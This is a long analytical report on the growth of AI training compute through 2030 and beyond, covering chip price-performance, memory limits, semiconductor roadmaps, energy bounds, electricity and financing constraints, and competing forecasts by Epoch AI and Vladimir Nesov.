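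This is the source of the 49% annual growth in price-performance since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers still chose the H100, whose price fell slowly from $30,000 to $26,000. Price-performance jumped when they moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. The GB200 and GB300 rose from 20% of spending in late 2024 to 79% a year later.

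Other companies' chips show the same kind of jump. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the TPUs it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip must have been about 20% more powerful, because the mix had shifted to newer models.

Longer-run estimates are lower. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024) implies a doubling every 2.6 years. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) uses 2.5 years, or 32% a year. In 2023, Epoch AI found a doubling every 2.1 years for 32-bit arithmetic on AI chips, or 39% a year, with a range of 27% to 54%. These ranges overlap, so the recent figure is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

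The recent figure also depends on how one counts a single chip, Nvidia's GB300. It is 50% faster than the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8 or 16 bits. Epoch AI rates it by its fastest format, in which it provides 2.33 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100. At 16 bits it provides only about 1.55 times as much, less than the GB200's 1.76. Using the GB300's 16-bit speed lowers growth between the first and last quarters from 40% a year to about 31%. (The 49% comes from a line fitted through all twelve quarters.) Much of the difference between the recent and longer-run estimates may therefore come from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which helps only developers who can use it.

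Profit margins also affect price-performance. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's high margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, price-performance would jump even if the chips didn't improve.

### When memory is the limit

A chip reaches its peak speed only if numbers arrive from memory fast enough. For a given task, its speed can be no higher than

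min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte),

where the last quantity is how many operations the chip does on each byte it reads. Generating text for one user is a bad case, because the chip has to read every parameter to produce each token and does only about two operations with it.

An H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits each, but only 0.07 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A B200 reads the same parameters in about 9 milliseconds. It is 2.4 times faster because its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times higher, and its higher arithmetic speed makes no difference. Storing the parameters at 4 bits would halve the reading time on either chip.

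Companies get around this by answering many users at once, so that each parameter read from memory serves all of them. In this example, an H100 would need a batch of nearly 300 users to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. But the chip also has to store and read the earlier text of every conversation, and loading the model leaves only 10 gigabytes of memory for this. Training uses more of a chip's computing capacity because it processes many tokens together.

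The imbalance has grown. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3, so the number of operations a chip could do per byte doubled about every five years. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, shows how misleading a ranking by peak speed can be. Its 16-bit speed is about 15% of the H100's and its score per dollar is a third as high, but its memory bandwidth is 20% higher. It can therefore generate text for a single user faster than an H100.

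Agents make memory even more important, because the text from each step becomes part of the input to the next. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an Nvidia post, reported that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request and that the company's new Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as a GB300 system. Three months later, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported gains on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, of over 10-fold for agents and at most twofold for training. Nvidia published all three performance figures and had reason to choose flattering tests, but a real improvement in memory and communication would also produce larger gains for agents than for training.

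Epoch AI has started to rate chips differently for this reason. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index of how well chips run models that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. For the same reason, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run agents grew faster than a count of operations per second would show.

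### Manufacturing in 2026

TSMC's newest processes improve power use more than density. The company gives these figures for each one:

| Process | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density | Production, as first announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (2 nm) | N3E (3 nm) | +10–15% | −25–30% | +15% | 2025 |
| A16 (1.6 nm) | N2P, an improved N2 | +8–10% | −15–20% | +7–10% | 2026 |
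| A14 (1.4 nm) | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | +20% | 2028 |

N2 introduced transistors whose control terminal surrounds all sides of the channel, the path the current takes. This reduces the leakage that ended Dennard scaling. A16 moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, leaving more room for signal wires on the front.

In the decades of Moore's law, a new generation usually doubled density. Schilling's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* describes A14 as "full node scaling", although it raises density by only about 20%. From N3E (volume production in late 2023) to A14 in 2028, density should rise by 38% and power at equal speed should fall by nearly half. At that rate, density would take about ten years to double.

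Process names make progress look much faster than it is. Until the 1990s, a name roughly matched a real length on the chip, but now it is just a label. On the roadmap of imec, a Belgian chip research centre, neighbouring transistors in the A14 generation are still about 45 nanometres apart, 32 times the 1.4 nanometres that the name stands for.

Whether transistors still get cheaper is disputed. New processes fit more of them on a wafer, but each wafer needs more steps and more expensive machines. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google presented figures showing that the cost per transistor had stopped falling after the 28-nanometre generation, which came out around 2012. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, and press estimates of how much more an N2 wafer costs than a 3-nanometre one have ranged from about 10% to 50%. With 15% more transistors on an N2 wafer, each transistor would be between 4% cheaper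 and 30% more expensive.

### Stacked transistors and thinner materials

imec's 2026 roadmap extends to 2038, but it no longer depends mainly on making transistors smaller. TechNews' *imec 公布製程藍圖* (2026) describes a shift towards smaller cells (the standard groups of transistors from which designers build circuits), vertical stacking, and better power delivery and cooling. The distance between transistors shrinks from 45 nanometres in 2028 to 42 around 2030 and 39 in 2038. That alone would raise density by only 15% in ten years.

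Most of the remaining gain has to come from shorter cells and stacking transistors. Logic circuits use two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite voltages and normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other, so the pair takes up much less area. Under the roadmap, cell height falls from about 64 nanometres in 2035–2036 to 50 nanometres in 2038, which adds another 28% to density.

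The expected date for stacked transistors has already slipped. In June, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reported that CFETs would become viable in the 0.7-nanometre generation, due around 2033. By November, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, expected commercial use only in the 0.5-nanometre generation, in 2036 (快科技, *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年*, 2026). No company has announced a date for mass production. TSMC has built a CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, and IBM has made stacked transistors in a process below one nanometre (Schilling, *NanoStack*). IBM thinks production could begin in as little as five years.

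Huawei already sells a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, that takes the less ambitious approach of stacking blocks of logic instead of individual transistors. 快科技 reports that this raised the chip's density by 53.5%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. But stacking also concentrates heat, which is a bigger problem for an AI chip using 1,000 watts than for a phone.

Manufacturers may eventually replace silicon in the channel with materials only a few atoms thick. A thinner channel is easier for the control terminal to switch off fully, so the transistor can be shorter without leaking. In June 2026 imec, TSMC and the lithography company ASML made both types of transistor from such materials on a full-sized 300-millimetre wafer. *TSMC, ASML and Imec push 2D transistors toward manufacturing* (Wang, 2026) calls this a step from the laboratory towards production. The transistors were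 50 nanometres apart, about as close as in current chips, and 94% of them worked, according to *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026). At that failure rate, an H100 would have 4.8 billion broken transistors, so reliability still needs to improve a great deal.

### The cost of each doubling

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip fabrication plant doubles every four years. A new plant cost about $14 billion in 2015, and at that rate one would have cost nearly $80 billion in 2025. Actual costs have risen more slowly. In 2025 TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six fabrication plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, or less than $28 billion per fabrication plant. Even so, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make the most advanced processors in large volumes, compared with about two dozen companies in the early 2000s.

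Research has become more expensive too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as

growth rate of transistor density / effective number of researchers.

Dividing the chip industry's research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker gives an estimate of the number of researchers. Transistor density kept growing about 35% a year, but sustaining that growth in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years. This estimate of the decline is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because some of the research went into making chips faster, more efficient or more specialized, which transistor counts don't measure.

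Falling productivity doesn't stop progress as long as the industry's revenue grows fast enough to pay for more research. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data. If that growth ended, the industry would find it much harder to keep increasing its research effort.

### The energy floor

Physics also sets a minimum energy for computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

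E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Practical switches need more, because heat would flip a bit held by so small an energy barrier almost at random. The chance of heat carrying an electron over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so an error rate of one in 10²⁰ needs a barrier of about 46 kT, or 66 times Landauer's limit.

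Current chips are far from the Landauer limit. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, so each 16-bit operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, an illustrative figure, the H100 would use about 250,000 times the minimum energy. Efficiency gains of 40% a year would take 37 years to close that gap. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, but nobody has built a competitive processor that way.

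Ordinary silicon chips will reach their efficiency limit much sooner, mainly because they also spend energy charging wires and lose some to leakage. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that these chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, that leaves about 16 years of progress, until around 2039. At the slower rate that Epoch AI found for 32-bit arithmetic, a doubling every three years, it leaves 23 years.

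### Is Moore's law over?

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Moore's law was dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, said it was alive. Both had commercial reasons for their views, as Nvidia was defending the high prices of its new graphics cards and Intel was spending heavily on new factories. They were also measuring different things. Huang was talking about cost, because wafers had become much more expensive and buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same price. Gelsinger was talking about the number of transistors in a package, which Intel aimed to raise to a trillion by 2030.

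| What doubles | Evidence | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | TSMC's N3E (2023) to A14 (planned for 2028) | about 10 years |
| Transistors per package | Nvidia's P100 (2016, 15.3 billion) to Rubin (2026, 336 billion) | 2.2 years |
| Transistors per dollar | press reports of wafer prices | no clear fall in cost |
| AI computing power per dollar | chips sold in 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

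Moore's own papers support both sides. By his 1965 definition, which depended on the lowest cost per component, the law has ended or nearly ended. But in 1975 he counted growth in chip size, and putting two dies in one package continues that growth in a more expensive form.

Moore's law, in the sense of rising transistor density, now contributes only a small part of the growth in AI price-performance. If TSMC meets its targets and the chips can be cooled, denser and faster transistors will raise computing power per square millimetre of silicon by about 12% a year between the N3E and A14 processes. Higher wafer prices will offset some of that gain. To keep price-performance growing at 30% to 50% a year, chip makers would have to get most of the improvement from design, packaging and memory, or accept lower profit margins.

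## Can spending, electricity and chip supply keep compute growing?

Training compute can probably keep growing by a factor of two to four each year until about 2030 if AI companies' revenue keeps rising quickly. Fivefold annual growth will be harder to sustain because part of it comes from running chips for longer and using a larger share of the world's chip supply, both of which will reach a limit within a few years.

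Chips improve in price-performance by about half each year, so any faster growth has to come from more money, longer runs or a larger share of existing chips. These growth rates multiply. With Epoch AI's figures for price-performance, the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, the leading developers' share of chips and the length of training runs, in that order, the total is

1.49 × 1.7 × 1.33 × 1.4 ≈ 4.7 times a year.

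This is close to the trend since 2020 of fivefold growth a year. The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods and the calculation assumes that developers put a constant fraction of their chips into their largest run. If the share of chips and the length of runs stop rising, growth falls to about 2.5 times a year. If spending levels off too, growth eventually falls to the 1.49 times a year that comes from better chips.

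### A larger share of the world's chips

The developers of the best-known models use less than half of the world's AI compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much each used for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at that time.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
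|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Much of the rest recommends posts and advertisements, runs models from smaller developers, or works on images, biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the chip industry by renting capacity that now serves other purposes. In May 2026 Epoch AI put their combined share at 15% to 20% and calculated how long this could last. If their compute grows 4 times a year and the world total grows 3 times, a 20% share becomes, after t years,

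20% × (4/3)^t.

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, or 6.6 years if it started at 15%. The result depends heavily on how fast the world total grows. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to November 2026, a 20% share would reach 100% in 3.7 years. In practice the two companies would reach a limit earlier, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and have their own models to train and run.

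Supply is already tight. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep growing 4 times a year, investment would then have to grow by 4 / 1.49, or about 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and grew 2.7 times a year, it would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

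Compute would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. In 2025, chip makers sold AI chips equivalent to about 13 million H100s, raising the total to 20 million. If spending had stayed at that level while chips improved 49% a year, and no one retired old chips, the total would still have doubled in 2026, then grown 1.7-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that the largest training runs use about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, capacity grows 2.3-fold and runs stay the same length, this share would roughly double every year and reach 26% in early 2029. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, expected a single run to use at most that share, because the largest company might hold a third of all AI capacity and could give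 perhaps 80% of it to training.

Epoch AI doubts the prediction that serving users will take chips away from training, because more training can reduce the compute needed to run a model, as in Jones's Hex experiments. In its example, a developer uses 100 units of compute to run its models and 1 to train them. If ten times as much training replaces 90% of the run-time compute, the developer could get the same results with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. A company that can make this trade has a reason to increase training and run-time compute together.

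### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If a developer plans to release a model in December, starting the run in April instead of January gives up three months of computing but allows the use of chips and training methods that are three months newer. Past a certain length, a developer who starts a month earlier loses more by using older chips and methods than they gain from the extra month of training.

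Epoch AI estimates that this point comes at around nine months. Let L be the length of the run in years and r the combined rate of progress in chips and software. For a fixed release date and chip budget, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−rL),

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that software improves 3 times a year and price-performance 1.35 times, so r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

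| Length of run | Effective compute, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Most of this limit on the length of training runs comes from software progress. If only chips improved, the best length would be more than three years. With software progress included, the 90% interval is 6 to 14 months, reflecting uncertainty about the rates of progress. The calculation assumes that a developer can't switch to better methods or chips halfway through a run. It leaves out growing budgets because Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started.

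At 1.4-fold growth a year, the longest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. They may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that frontier training runs had reportedly settled at about two months. In its podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker expected no further increase because time for research and development had become too valuable, and put the remaining growth in compute at 2.5 to 3 times a year. If two months is right, developers could still quadruple the length of their runs, but according to the table, this would only double their effective compute, and only once. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute drops to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

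### The time it takes to build

Larger projects also take longer to finish. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, for different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
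| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. These delays add up because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold one, see whether the resulting models earn money, and then decide about the next. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this until about 2035, reducing average growth to 1.5 times a year.

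Investors might not wait for each step if model tests or revenue from smaller models gave them enough confidence. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Epoch AI thought the effect might be as small as four months for each tenfold increase, but it was confident that lead times would slow growth somewhat.

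The slowdown had not appeared by 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. According to the essay, Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana would not pass 1.5 gigawatts until late 2029 or 2030. But in November 2026 Epoch AI expected it to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would require about 2 gigawatts even with chips twice as efficient as those OpenAI used in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build, close to the low end of its earlier estimate.

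Lead times limit a developer's total compute more directly than they limit its largest training run. A company whose new data center is late can still put more of its existing chips into one run, and Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two. But the company would then have fewer chips for experiments, which might slow the discovery of better algorithms.

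### Chips, packaging and memory

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came out and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Growing budgets and better chips can account for the recent rate. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending about 70% a year, and multiplying that 1.7-fold growth by a 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips gives 2.5. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total number of H100-equivalents, which tripled in 2025, will eventually slow to growing 2.5 times a year.

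The supply of AI chips depends on memory and packaging as well as processors. Each processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which can deliver data much faster than ordinary memory, and packaging connects the two through very fine wiring on a shared base. In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory, rather than processor production, were limiting the supply of AI chips. It expected manufacturers to expand both, and estimated that by 2030 a developer could use the equivalent of about 100 million H100 chips in one training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

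That estimate looks reasonable if supply keeps growing at its present rate. If supply grows 2.5 times a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and a run on 100 million would need 13% of them. At 1.5 times a year, the total would be only about 100 million, and the same run would need every AI chip in the world.

The same analysis compared the chip limit with others that might stop a training run from growing:

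| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several regions (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips (20–400 million H100-equivalents) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays between steps of the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The last limit is that a network's layers have to run one after another, and each update has to finish before the next begins. More chips can process more text at once, but beyond a point this makes each update less useful. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, over 200 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, would be possible by 2030. It expected power to become the limit first and chips second.

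### Electricity

To estimate how much power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024:

1. Meta trained it with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, which makes 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger.
3. By 2030 chips should be about 4 times more efficient, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers should save another factor of 2, and runs 3 times as long would spread the work over more time. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.
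4. Dividing 5,000 by 24 leaves about 200 times Meta's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

The factor of 3 for longer runs now looks doubtful. Llama's training took 72 days, and if the 2030 run takes no longer, it would need about 17 gigawatts. Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centers in the United States, had a peak capacity of about 5 gigawatts in 2024, and Epoch AI thought it might reach 10 by 2030. A 17-gigawatt run would have to use data centers in several regions.

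Google has already trained a model, Gemini Ultra, across more than one data center. For the largest runs, the connections between sites would have to carry 4 to 20 million gigabits a second, which Epoch AI considered achievable. It also thought a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could have them within three to five years. The equipment to supply the power would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs, making a run more expensive but not impossible.

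Electricity may be a tighter limit on the whole AI industry than on any single training run. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centers would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency's earlier *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* had projected a rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) adds that the agency expected AI's part of this demand to triple.

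This is much less electricity than the AI industry would need at its current pace. Tripling in five years is growth of about 1.25 times a year. If chips also do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy each year, total compute can grow only 1.7 times a year, not 2.5. A rough calculation for the chips themselves gives a similar result:

1. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each.
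2. At that rate, the 16 million then running worldwide would use about 150 terawatt-hours a year at full power.
3. If compute grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency 1.4 times, electricity use grows 1.8 times a year, or about 18-fold in five years.
4. AI would then use around 2,800 terawatt-hours a year by the end of 2030, nearly three times the IEA's projection for all data centers.

Either the IEA is too cautious or the growth of compute will slow well before 2030. The IEA's projection is of demand, not a physical limit, and it allows for problems that companies may solve. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists delays in connecting data centers to the grid and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can now supply.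 Epoch AI is more optimistic and cites projections that AI's power use will grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. With the same gain in efficiency, this would let compute grow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8 each year.

### Borrowed money

For most of the boom, the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, paid for data centers out of their profits. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that the five largest owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits, so if it keeps growing faster than profits, they will have to borrow the difference. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside investors, mostly as debt.

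Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of these commitments don't appear as debt in the companies' accounts. A separate company borrows the money and builds the data center, while the hyperscaler promises to lease it or guarantees part of the loan.

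The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The Bank warned that these connections make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. It also thought that AI companies' demand for capital might be raising interest rates worldwide, which would make new data centers more expensive to finance.

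Debt lets companies build before the revenue arrives, but it makes growth more fragile. A company that pays for construction from its profits can slow down after a bad year, but one with large debts has to keep making payments and may have to cut its building plans sharply if lenders lose confidence. The Bank said that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Those expectations change quickly. In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered. The Bank found that the UK financial system had been resilient. It was warning about what could happen in a worse shock, and its report doesn't show that investment has started to fall.

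### Two forecasts for 2030 and beyond

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that money will end the rapid growth of compute within a few years. Nesov compared the machines used for training instead of the training runs themselves:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. A data center in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power. That is growth of 3.55 times a year.
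2. The cost of the largest system was rising about 2.35 times a year. From around $25 billion in 2026, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.
3. Nesov considered $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.
4. Once spending stops rising, only better price-performance is left, at about 1.4 times a year. Since ln 3.55 / ln 1.4 is 3.8, growth becomes nearly four times slower.

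Computing power would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. If price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, which is the newer figure, the second increase would take 19 years instead of 22, or 3.2 times as long as the first.

Readers of the post objected that chip makers would have to cut their profit margins if spending stopped rising, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov answered that even removing the margins entirely would save less than three of the 22 years. On the other hand, price-performance might improve more slowly if the chip industry's revenue stopped growing, because the industry has needed ever more research to keep up the same rate of progress. In the discussion, Nesov accepted that spending would probably keep rising by around 10% a year in the long run, which would bring the date forward from 2050 to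 about 2045.

In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the 2025 report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year and to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It found none of the reasons it considered for a slowdown convincing. Developers can generate training data with AI models when human text runs short, and they can spread a training run across several sites when one lacks power. If they find more efficient algorithms, they will probably still increase compute, as they have before. Epoch AI did not expect power to become a bottleneck before 2028 and thought the problem could be solved after that.

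The two forecasts are closer than their conclusions suggest:

| | Nesov | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training system | grows 2.35× a year | grows 1.9× a year |
| Cost in 2030 if the trend continues | $770 billion | about $200 billion |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028–2029 | 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 |
| Growth in compute after that | 1.4× a year | no forecast |

If compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year after reaching 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, it will double in about two years and reach Epoch AI's figure of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 or 2031. Nesov expected faster growth followed by an earlier slowdown. Training runs have so far been smaller than Nesov's figures imply. The Abilene site was supposed to be able to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, but the largest known run that year, GPT-6 Astra's, used less than a quarter of that. To grow from that run to 10²⁹ FLOP by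 the end of 2030, training compute has to roughly triple each year. OpenAI's training compute has grown at that average rate since GPT-4, so reaching Epoch AI's figure by 2030 no longer requires a return to fivefold growth.

The forecasts differ mainly in how fast they assume AI revenue will rise. Epoch AI assumed that the leading developers' revenue would keep roughly tripling each year, and found that this would pay for investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Nesov used today's largest technology companies as a guide and estimated that a product mildly useful to almost everyone might earn around $100 billion a year, which would not support a $770 billion training system. To earn enough, AI would have to do a substantial part of people's paid work, a market worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.

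So far revenue has grown at least as fast as Epoch AI assumed. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. Anthropic's reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May. If the two companies' combined revenue triples every year from $29 billion, it will pass $250 billion in 2027 and approach $800 billion at the end of 2028. If it only doubles every year, it will be around $460 billion at the end of 2029. Either path could plausibly support a $200 billion training system in 2030, since a company can use the same chips for several years. But these figures are revenue, not profit, and customers spending $29 billion a year is weak evidence that they will spend ten times as much.

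By May 2026 Epoch AI had moved close to Nesov's long-run view. It wrote that the growth in frontier developers' compute could not continue for many years unless AI transformed the economy, though it expected no sudden stop. They therefore disagree about the 2020s mostly over timing, and a few years of strong revenue growth would make Epoch AI right. Growth after 2030 needs much more than that, because by then each further doubling of investment would add hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars a year.

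Governments or companies could also slow the growth of compute on purpose. Epoch AI lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons why growth might fall below the trend before 2030. Limits would be easier to enforce on hardware than on software, because few companies can make the most advanced chips, five companies own most of the AI compute, and a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build and is hard to hide. A cap on the size of training runs would still let the world's stock of chips grow and run existing models for more people, while a cap on chip production or data centers would slow both training and use. US export limits already restrict China's supply of chips without limiting the world's total.

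## How much of AI's progress does compute explain, and what would slower growth do?

Growth in training compute accounts for about 30% to 70% of the improvement in language models since 2020, on a logarithmic scale, if current estimates of software progress are roughly right. The range is wide because software progress is hard to measure and some important new methods help only in large training runs. Slower growth in compute would probably slow software progress too, unless AI systems do enough of the research themselves to make up for it.

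### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation "are ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, because that helps within the few years a project lasts. Over a somewhat longer period, computation becomes far cheaper. Programs that rely on search and learning can use all the extra computation, while those built on researchers' knowledge stop improving.

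Sutton's first two examples are chess and Go. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov with deep search. In Go, years of work on avoiding search proved useless once programs could search and learn on a large scale. He saw the same pattern in computer vision and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

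Go supports Sutton's argument well, since AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Chess supports it less clearly, because Deep Blue's team spent most of the time between its two matches on chess knowledge. But in 2020, a year after Sutton's essay, Stockfish's developers made a trained neural network the default way to judge positions, as he would have expected.

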